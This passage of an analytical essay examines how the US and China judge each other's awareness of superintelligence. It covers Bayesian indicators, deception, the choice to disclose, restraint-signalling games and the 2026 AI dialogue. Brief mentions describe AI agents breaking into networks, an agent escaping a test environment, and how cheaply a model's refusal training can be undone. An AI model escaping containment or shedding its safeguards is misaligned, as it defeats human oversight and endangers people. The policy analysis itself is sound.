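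Chinese officials similarly distrust American warnings. Sullivan says they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. When American researchers and executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In July, Xi had spoken against placing one country's security above that of others, a remark the Wall Street Journal took as aimed at American chip controls.

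The suspicion has some basis. In the essay where he warned about a Chinese lead, Amodei also openly called for continued chip export controls and other measures to slow China. But a Chinese official could easily go too far and conclude that the safety concern is false because containment would serve American interests, when an American company can fear both its own technology and China.

Chinese diplomats treat American talk of AI's dangers as a plan to hold China back, while Trump sees much the same talk as helping China. He wrote that the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres was China, and he has accused China of encouraging Americans to oppose new data centres. If either government sincerely warned about superintelligence, the other could easily dismiss the warning as an attempt to slow its rival.

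### How confident a reader can be

Chinese regulators and party publications almost certainly recognise loss of control as a possible danger, because they have said so repeatedly to domestic audiences. Published Chinese policy also favours wide adoption of AI, and at least a few Chinese companies want to go much further. Official concern about control probably grew in 2026. Chinese leaders may have voiced this concern partly to embarrass the United States over the Hugging Face attack, but the regulator's 2025 warning came before the attack.

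There is much less evidence about whether Xi believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. According to Mint, he has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, which might refer to military competition or to trade. An opinion article in The Western Journal argues from both governments' public positions that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence. That may be true, but a government that believed in it would have good reason not to say so. There is nearly as little public evidence about Trump's beliefs, despite his many statements.

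Neither government has publicly threatened to attack a rival's AI projects to prevent a monopoly. Even firm proof of Xi's beliefs would not show whether he was ready to act on them.

An American official using only public evidence might reasonably put the chance of Chinese awareness anywhere between 20% and 60%. In the earlier example, the leading state held back only if it put that chance above 78%, and even at 60% it expected to gain about 23 from pushing ahead.

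## Evidence that would reveal a difference in understanding

An American official who relied on the public record could put the chance of Chinese awareness anywhere between 20% and 60%. Reading more of the same record would not narrow the range much, because at least three quite different governments could have produced that record. China promotes AI in factories and hospitals, has fewer advanced chips than the United States and has announced no crash programme to build superintelligence.

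### Three rivals that look alike

An unaware government buys robots because it wants robots, and it has no reason to attack a foreign AI project.

A government may instead be aware of superintelligence's importance and want to build it, but have too few chips. It puts the chips it has into factory software because that at least brings a return. Such a government could be more dangerous to the leader than one with plenty of chips, since it cannot win the race and may see sabotage as its only option.

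A government that appears unaware may be hiding what it knows. It might have a secret frontier AI project, or a plan to disable its rival's, and publish policies on robots and smart hospitals so that nobody looks further.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate from early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer says Chinese companies lack the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies have only because export controls deny them the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but left them in small, underused data centres. On this view, China had enough chips but didn't build the clusters because it didn't believe in AGI. This is a good argument against an absolute shortage, but even a determined government would find it hard to pool a million chips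 of mixed quality with many owners.

Selling China more chips would be a better test, and the United States has tried it on a small scale. Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had largely refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that Beijing did let DeepSeek buy some. A government desperate to build superintelligence soon would presumably have bought every chip it could. But one that expected the contest to last ten years might turn them down to give Chinese chipmakers customers, so the refusal is stronger evidence against urgency than against awareness.

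### What an observation is worth

An indicator is useful only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the others. Almost every government praises AI, so praise is very weak evidence of awareness. The strength of an indicator is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the rival is aware divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival is unaware.

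To update a belief, an analyst turns the probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back. A 30% belief that the rival is aware means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Suppose three pieces of evidence then arrive, with ratios chosen for illustration:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief that the rival is aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% |
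| The best laboratories stop publishing | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| A leader gives a speech on AI and national power | 1.2 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Spies find a dedicated state project | 5 | 5.14 | 84% |

In the simple game, the last step would take the leader past the 0.78 threshold at which it holds back.

However, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the rival is aware, and these three probably aren't. A government that starts a dedicated project would also tell its laboratories to stop publishing, and its leaders would mention AI more often. If one decision produced all three, an analyst who knows about the project learns almost nothing more from the lack of publications and the leaders' remarks. The estimated probability that the rival is aware should then be close to 68%, which comes from applying only the ratio of 5, and the leader pushes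 ahead.

Treating indicators as independent when they share a source overstates the evidence, and the error grows with the number of indicators. Ten speeches with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a 30% belief to 73% if they were independent, but only to 34% if all ten speakers were repeating one party directive.

News reports can mislead in the same way. *The Straits Times* and *Information Age* both described Chinese travel restrictions on AI researchers in 2026, but they relied on the same Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed sources, so the two articles are not independent confirmations.

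A ratio for awareness also combines two kinds of aware rival. Suppose the initial 30% probability of awareness consists of 20% for a rival that is short of chips and 10% for one that is concealing its awareness. Spies would find a dedicated project in 40% of cases if the rival were concealing one, 10% if it were short of chips and 4% if it were unaware, perhaps by misreading a prestige project. The combined ratio is 5, as in the table. But the discovery raises the probability that the rival is concealing its awareness from 10% to 45%, and the probability that it is short of chips only from 20% to 23%.

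### Ten indicators

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET (2022) proposed a permanent system for following Chinese progress towards general AI through public sources. They built a prototype "watchboard" and said the United States had nothing like it. They concentrated on research, but a watchboard for strategic awareness would also need to cover what governments do.

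| Indicator | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official speeches | Awareness, if leaders tell their own officials that one lead in AI could settle the balance of power | Leaders bluff, conceal and flatter industries, and key terms are ambiguous |
| Budgets | Awareness, if the state pays for frontier research that has no commercial return | The same chips and data centres serve ordinary industry, and a poor state may spend little on a high priority |
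| Chips concentrated in one frontier project | Awareness, and enough chips to act on it | A company may do this for profit, and fast networks may make one site unnecessary |
| Secrecy and travel rules for researchers | The state considers what they know valuable | Governments also guard trade secrets and try to stop emigration |
| Falling publication | The state may be hiding its best work | Companies also stop publishing to protect their profits |
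| Intelligence priorities | Awareness, if spies look for a rival's unreleased models and its leaders' plans for them | Spies steal commercial technology all the time |
| Protection of data centres | The state expects a foreign attack on them | Owners also fear criminals, drones and power cuts |
| Military planning documents | Awareness, if planners study the loss of nuclear deterrence to AI, or attacks on AI projects | Staff officers plan for many wars that leaders never consider |
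| Demands made in negotiations | Awareness, if the state offers something valuable in return for limits on frontier AI | All three kinds of rival would ask for chips |
| Reactions to a rival's breakthrough | Awareness, if leaders treat it as a danger to national survival | Embarrassment or fear of cyberattacks can cause a similar rush |

Official plans are the easiest of these to find but among the hardest to use. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* interprets the AI+ plan of August 2025 as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had already described the AI+ initiative as "AI + literally anything but AGI". The Jamestown analysis lists many programmes with *tongyong* AI in their names, from a Beijing research institute founded in 2020 to competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia. But it also says Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed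 AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If a speech counts as evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not it mentions AGI, it cannot help distinguish a state that has those ambitions from one that does not.

Counting words is no more reliable in English. A Chinese watchboard that searched American documents for "super intelligence" would have wrongly registered Trump's renaming order as a very large rise in strategic awareness.

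### Travel rules

China's travel restrictions are the best-documented behavioural indicator of 2026. In May, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). That month the State Council introduced exit bans for people who break the rules on importing and exporting technology. An analyst quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said only actual cases would show outsiders how widely Beijing applies the bans.

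China's travel restrictions on AI researchers are weak evidence that it thinks they could decide the balance of power. A government that believed this would certainly impose them, but Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms too, whose secrets vary widely in importance. It may also have had other reasons to keep AI researchers at home. Its officials had just seen the American company Meta buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion, and they ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that American salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars were reason enough to stop people leaving.

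If an unaware government had a 50% chance of imposing such rules and an aware one had a 75% chance, seeing the rules would raise a 30% belief that Beijing is aware to 39%. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing had restricted only people who work on self-improving AI, but the family rules also cover chip executives, as one would expect of a government protecting a whole industry.

### Money and chips

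In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that the AGI projects of China's industry ministry called for data centres with only 1,024 chips, and that the ministry had grouped these projects with the metaverse. Exame reports that in September 2026 the same ministry planned clusters of up to 100,000 chips and aimed to raise national computing capacity for AI more than fourfold by 2030. The ministry expected investment of 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) in information infrastructure over five years.

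The larger clusters are some evidence of a change of mind, but the money is weaker evidence because it also covers networks and ordinary data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone when Brookings published *China is running multiple AI races*. By this measure the United States is much more aware than China, but the spending comes from companies that expect to sell something. A Chinese analyst who treated their budgets as a measure of the US government's beliefs would overestimate Washington's awareness.

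Other Chinese plans favour spreading computing power widely. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials and engineers at a conference in Shanghai in July presented a national grid that would let anyone draw on AI computing as they draw on electricity. In October Xi warned against "disorderly expansion" of computing centres. A leader who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest would probably worry less about building too many computing centres.

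However, the grid could make the old indicator less reliable. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie in the party journal *Qiushi*. Liu cites tests in which engineers trained a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart with 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. He was promoting such networks, and a test is easier than a frontier training run. But if the result holds, China could run a huge project without a huge building that satellites could photograph. Analysts would then need a spy or an informant to find out who decides what the chips are used for.

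### Reactions and demands

Every government has to respond in some way to a rival's AI breakthrough, and its response may show what it understands about AI. But it is hard to know how a government without that understanding would have responded. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and promised new AI laws. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains such changes by a cycle that began in 2017, in which Chinese leaders loosen control and use AI for growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong. An American who saw stricter rules after a Chinese success might think Beijing had discovered the danger of superintelligence, when it was only following this pattern.

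The reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is more informative because the breakthrough was American. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive weapon, and also asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. They planned no immediate action against the company, but were considering sanctions and trade blacklists, the tools of a commercial dispute, in case Washington punished Chinese AI firms. Even an aware government might have responded this mildly, because Mythos was not a superintelligence and attacking Anthropic over it would have been reckless.

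Negotiations produce similar evidence. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks are how "we get visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Either government could have these aims without fearing a monopoly on superintelligence.

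The concessions a government offers would be more revealing. Suppose Chinese negotiators offered lasting access to rare earths, which American industry badly needs, in return for a limit on the size of American training runs. A government unaware of the threat would be unlikely to offer that trade, since it would be giving up leverage to prevent something it did not fear. If they offered the same access in return for chips, the Americans would learn only that China wanted chips.

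### Deliberate deception

A government that wants to hide its awareness will start with the signals that are easiest to fake. It can easily write speeches about elderly care and tell researchers to keep publishing minor results. But if it moved chips away from a secret project to look uninterested, it would lose the project. Analysts should therefore give more weight to evidence that a government could not fake without a serious sacrifice.

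Analysts should also ask why a challenger would hide its understanding of the danger. MAIM works only if the leader knows that the challenger understands it, so a challenger that does and wants to deter has a strong reason to say so. Concealment makes sense for a state that hopes to overtake its rival in secret or sabotage it by surprise. Silence would hurt a state that understood the danger, was short of chips and hoped for American restraint, so the lack of any public threat from Beijing over superintelligence is mild evidence that China is not such a state. The evidence is only mild because a threat might bring still tighter chip controls, and because China could have delivered one privately.

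A government might also feign concern about superintelligence. If it learned that the Americans took the idea seriously, it might start issuing warnings to win concessions on chips.

Analysts can be drawn to deception as an explanation because it fits any observation. If an analyst thinks an unaware China would promote factory robots 90% of the time and a China concealing a programme would do so 95% of the time, each new robot plan has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of concealment, which makes it very weak evidence of a hidden programme.

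### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks as one's own side does. An American who believes that AGI will come from software improving itself in giant data centres will look for such centres in China and, if there are none, conclude that China isn't trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that Chinese thinking leans towards the view that human-level intelligence needs experience of the physical world. If so, Beijing might one day decide to race for AGI by spending heavily on robots, and Washington would see only a manufacturing programme. Chinese laboratories might also do work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI, even if the laboratories didn't describe it that way.

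The generalisation is broad, and companies such as Alibaba and Z.AI talk about self-improving software much as Americans do. A government may also be fully committed to AGI without being strategically aware in the sense that matters for deterrence. If it expects general intelligence to emerge slowly from millions of robots, it may not believe that anyone could win a decisive advantage in a few months.

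Chinese analysts can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic are carrying out a plan made in Washington, because leading companies in China must assist the state. In July 2026, Trump said he did not want restrictions to put America "second to China," according to The Business Times. Analysts who made this mistake would hear an order to the companies, while an American reader would hear a president reluctant to regulate them.

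### Governments that contain several opinions

Estimates of whether "China" is aware treat a government of many ministries as one person. ChinaTalk's two debaters both quote real Chinese officials and advisers, who may sincerely disagree with one another. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, called the technology the "strategic commanding height in great power competition." Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

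The analyst has to work out whose opinion would reach the people who could order an attack. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes shows how hard this is. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. If Xue wrote that superintelligence could end Chinese independence, he might be reporting what ministers believe, trying to persuade them or speaking for himself.

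A provincial competition for AI start-ups is very weak evidence of Xi's understanding, but a change in what the armed forces must prepare for would be much stronger, because commanders cannot make such a change on a scholar's advice alone.

### Why silence proves little

Suppose an open country would show a clear sign of awareness 90% of the time if it were aware, and a misleading sign 10% of the time if it were not. Analysts who put the chance of awareness at 30% and then see no sign should lower their estimate to about 5%. If the country is secretive and would show a sign only 20% of the time when aware, with the same 10% rate of misleading signs, they should lower it only to about 28%.

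Each additional year without evidence of a difference in understanding tells us less than it seems to, because the same secrecy would explain every year. The lack of evidence is more informative if capable people have searched hard and had a motive to find some.

Awareness of what superintelligence would mean is also much easier to hide than a project to build it. A secret programme needs chips, electricity and engineers, while a dozen officials could agree, leaving almost no evidence, to attack an American project if it gets too close. Satellite photographs that show no giant cluster are therefore decent evidence that China isn't building superintelligence, but poor evidence that its leaders have never thought about it. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed even a transformative research project in a provincial laboratory, and officials' views would be harder to detect.

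### What should change a mind

If Beijing moved chips from its AI+ programmes to a single laboratory that answered to the top leadership, that would be evidence that it understands the strategic importance of advanced AI. A government interested mainly in applications would not divert chips from them. If all the leading Chinese companies stopped releasing their models openly within a few months of each other, including those that profit from openness, commercial motives would be a poor explanation. Sabotage of an American training run by an intruder who stole nothing would be stronger evidence still, provided investigators could trace the attack to Beijing, because it would show readiness to act as well as understanding.

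There would be reason to doubt that Chinese leaders understand the strategic importance of advanced AI if chips became plentiful in China and the government still scattered them among provinces and industries, since scarcity could no longer be the explanation. A muted response to an alarming event would also raise doubts. If an American company demonstrated fully automated AI research and Chinese leaders, in conversations they thought were private, discussed only market share, it would be hard to maintain that they were aware of what was at stake. If Chinese companies kept publishing their best models, that would be evidence against a secret bid for monopoly, but weaker evidence against awareness in general, because a state that is behind may want to give away whatever reduces its rival's lead.

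Those who think China is racing to superintelligence and those who doubt it would both do well to write down such tests in advance, as ChinaTalk did in early 2025. It said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal that China had begun to race. By late 2026 the industry ministry was planning computing clusters a hundred times larger than before, and official publications carried much stronger warnings about AI. But the clusters were part of a plan to supply the whole economy, and the warnings were mostly about AI escaping human control or hostile foreigners using it against the party and the country's infrastructure. A government could fear both without expecting superintelligence to decide the balance of power. This evidence should have made sceptics slightly less sure, but there was still no known project dedicated to superintelligence.

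## Whether and how to correct a rival's mistaken beliefs

A government that thinks its rival has missed the importance of superintelligence could explain it to them. This would give the rival a reason to threaten sabotage, as deterrence under MAIM requires, but also a reason to start a race or to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this dilemma in his newsletter Import AI but did not resolve it.

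The case for disclosure is strongest if the rival will find out anyway. In the earlier example, an unaware challenger had an 83% chance of becoming aware within five years. A leader that expects this can influence only the timing and source of the discovery. If the leader explains the situation during a calm period, the rival has time to ask questions, whereas a rival that works it out from a stolen document during a crisis will wonder what else the leader has hidden.

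Disclosure also reduces the leader's own uncertainty. In the earlier example, an attack was most likely when the challenger was probably aware but the leader did not yet believe that it was. A leader that has briefed the challenger knows at least that the challenger has heard the argument. Volunteering the explanation is also some evidence that the leader is not seeking a monopoly, since a leader that wanted one would prefer an ignorant rival. Suspicious officials on the challenger's side may still see the explanation as a trick to make them accept limits on their own AI.

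Silence makes sense if a government believes that its rival will stay unaware until the danger has passed, or that awareness would lead the rival to attack. In support of the second belief, Burdette and Demelash found that leaders who expect a decisive and lasting advantage have the strongest motive for preventive war. Silence also makes sense if superintelligence would not bring such an advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that it would, as does Fearon. If no such advantage is possible, a government that persuades an indifferent rival otherwise replaces a true belief with a false one, and may start a war.

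A government seeking a monopoly would also choose silence. Officials who recommend silence to keep the peace may therefore find themselves allied with colleagues who want a monopoly.

### Whether silence is still possible

Nobody can now keep the idea of superintelligence secret. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. Two days earlier, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

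Officials may hear a prediction without believing it, and those who read such predictions every week may stop paying attention to them. Trump's term "SI" can mean any kind of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest in November but did not discuss what it meant. Each could have left without knowing whether the other expects machines far beyond human ability.

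A government can still keep secret whether its intelligence agencies believe the laboratories' predictions, what unreleased models can do, and how it would respond to a foreign project. A Chinese minister would learn more from an American official who privately confirmed those predictions and explained why Washington believed them than from another essay by an executive.

### Warnings, red lines, published tests and inspections

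A private warning reveals what the sender fears and, if it is detailed enough to convince, may also reveal how the sender found out. Patell and Guest call private assurances "cheap talk", since anyone can make them, though they think that officials who stress the same aims year after year provide some evidence. A warning is more convincing if the receiver can check part of it. For example, an American official could describe an experiment in which AI systems did research unaided, and Chinese laboratories could try to repeat it, but if they succeeded, the warning would have helped them catch up.

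Public reassurance has the same weakness. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An American government that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would have said the same. In the same talk Colby insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, which a Chinese listener might consider more important. He also said he thought the Chinese understood that Washington was not trying to strangle them, but he could be wrong, as Truman was about what Stalin had understood at Potsdam.

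Declaring a red line goes further, because the sender states what it would do. In TIME, MAIM's proponents argue that the United States must make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence will provoke retaliation. Chinese leaders would learn from such a declaration that Washington considers superintelligence worth fighting over, which is valuable information if they had not thought so themselves. They would have reason to believe it if the United States had the means to act and would lose credibility by not acting. The drawback is that Washington would then have to enforce the line or lose face. If the line applied only to foreign projects, Beijing could also reasonably take it as the announcement of an American monopoly and conclude that it should hurry or strike first.

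A state can give its rival evidence of its progress by publishing what its models can do. The rival will find this most convincing if it can run the tests itself, as American analysts can with Chinese models whose weights are public. But the publishing state gives away technical knowledge and perhaps loses customers, and if the two sides turn out to be close, both may cut corners on safety. Sharing tests, one of the aims of the US–China dialogue, would give away less than sharing models. If both sides used the same tests, they could at least stop arguing about whether a gap is 3% or 28%, though they would still have to trust each other's account of unreleased models.

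Inspection could reduce the need for trust. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to verify two claims before it could be fully confident that American AI was no threat to its survival. The first is that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous abilities or will refuse to use them. The second is that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Checking the first is hard because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had altered the model since they tested it. Checking the second might require them to track most of the country's large computing facilities. Inspections would expose American trade secrets and give a possible attacker a better list of targets.

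### A game about hidden intentions

Even if China fully understands superintelligence, it may fear what the United States would do with it. Patell and Guest, who work at the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could reassure China of its restraint, meaning its decision not to threaten other countries' survival even with AI that would make this easy. China cannot see whether the United States is restrained or aggressive, and an aggressive United States would have strong reason to pretend to be restrained.

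A small game, with payoffs chosen for illustration, shows why pretence is hard to defeat. It has four steps:

1. The United States learns its own type, restrained or aggressive, and China does not.
2. The United States pays for a signal of restraint, or doesn't.
3. China attacks the American project or waits.
4. If the project survives, the United States either dominates China or leaves it alone.

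Both types value a peaceful lead at 60. The aggressive type values domination at 120, and the restrained type doesn't want it. Attacks succeed 80% of the time, and either type loses 60 when one does. China thinks there is a 60% chance that it faces the aggressive type. This is above the 50% threshold from the earlier calculation, so China will attack unless something reassures it.

A restrained United States would expect a payoff of −36 if attacked and 60 if not, so it would spend up to 96 to avoid an attack. An aggressive United States would expect −24 if attacked and would spend up to 144 to avoid it. Because an aggressive United States would spend any sum that a restrained one would spend on proving its good intentions, China learns nothing about which type it faces from seeing the money spent.

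Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion in general terms. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war, because it gets to dominate afterwards, so it will always copy a signal whose cost does not depend on its later behaviour. They sort signals by when the state pays and whether restraint would spare it the cost:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later restraint | Example |
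|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | Building a military base to show commitment to an ally |
| Installment | Later | None | Maintaining the base |
| Tying hands | Later | The state avoids the cost | Losing a reputation by breaking a public promise |
| Reducible | At once | The state recovers some or all of the cost | Leaving assets with a third party |

The last two kinds can change what the aggressive type does. Suppose the United States forfeits 40 if it dominates China. The aggressive type accepts the arrangement, waits until it is safe from attack and then breaks its promise, because domination is still worth 80 (120 − 40), more than the 60 it gets from keeping it. If the penalty is 70, domination is worth only 50, so the aggressive type keeps its promise and China no longer needs to know which type it faces.

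The signal separates the two types only if the aggressive one prefers the risk of attack to giving up domination. Suppose China does not dare to bomb a nuclear power and can only use sabotage, which works 30% of the time. An aggressive United States that refused the penalty would expect 0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 120 = 66, slightly more than the 60 it would get by accepting. A restrained United States that refused would face the same sabotage and expect only 24, so it accepts. China can then tell the two types apart, but only because it has so little power to stop either.

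Superintelligence makes it harder for a state to convince a rival that it will keep its promises, for two reasons that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a shift in power could weaken the penalties for breaking a promise. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied, and a state that no longer depended on the international system might not care about its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if they gained from it. The second is that a state's intentions can change, although standard signalling models assume they stay fixed. China must also consider what later presidents might intend, and gaining power may change a leader's intentions.

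### What Washington could offer

Patell and Guest's near-term measures would mainly make aggression more awkward. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which define how they want their AI to behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tighten its internal rules on the use of AI and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes.

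Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, because the president can keep most of Congress uninformed about it, possibly permanently.

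Hardware that prevents AI systems from acquiring particular abilities might be more convincing, but it could take several years to develop. It also might not be enough, since an AI that doesn't design weapons can still do research that leads to them. Any limits would have to carry over to successor systems, as in the built-in rule Delaney considered.

Patell and Guest describe three further ideas as speculative:

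- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. The difficulties are agreeing on a large enough sum, deciding when an asset should go back, and stopping a very powerful United States from seizing it. Chips avoid the second difficulty, because their owner can go on using them while they remain abroad.
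- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had begun. A simpler rule, such as a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace, might be easier to trust.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, in which sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous.

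They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today, and they are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. China's fear depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. If China puts these chances at 90%, 80% and 75%, each assuming the one before is true, the overall chance of domination is 54% and China attacks. Modest measures, none of which has to be convincing on its own, could lower the last figure to 65%. The overall chance would then be 47%, and China would wait.

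The measures may also alert a rival that had not been worried. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are coming, but they expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because the rules would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That is plausible if China already fears American superintelligence. If it doesn't, promising not to use superintelligence against China would be a form of disclosure, and Washington would face the original dilemma again.

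### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit, Xi and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and add the incident channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

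Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the talks, which the commerce ministry places under the trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement may be practical, since the two men already know each other. But a warning about national survival is easier to mistake for a bargaining move if it comes from an official who is also negotiating tariffs.

In the autumn, it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would have to share, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling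 each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the talks to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the social media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), proposed that China and the United States begin by agreeing what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The article argued that without such reports nobody could build up a record of cases or see how the risks were changing. It cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The account is linked to China's state broadcaster, and although the article is not a government document, Beijing often uses the account to explain its position on trade.

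After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what their "joint guardrails" would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This agreement would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

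A joint text would have made the agreement common knowledge. Instead, one side has announced a rule and the other has published a more general statement, so each could later accuse the other of breaking a promise it never made. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next session of the dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In an opinion article for Caixin on the 24th, Gilad Abiri still described it as planned for that month. He wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government seems to have announced that the session had taken place. Other contacts continued. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November,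 and The Korea Times expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time within days.

### What the channel could correct

The incident channel is best suited to accidents that look like attacks, such as an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese power company's network. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that such an incident was not deliberate. A phone call denying intent would not be enough, since a guilty government would make the same call. But if American engineers identified the agent's accounts and shut it down while Chinese engineers watched the intrusion stop, China would have evidence it could check.

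A channel for reporting incidents would only partly help a state judge a rival's readiness for sabotage. It could show that a particular incident was an accident, but no government will use it to disclose malicious code it has hidden for later use. A saboteur might even report its own attack as an accident.

The dialogue could slightly improve each state's estimates of the other's progress, through shared tests and incident reports. A report that an agent escaped from a secure test environment, for example, would reveal some of the agent's capabilities to the rival state. Companies and governments will be aware of this when they decide what to report, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

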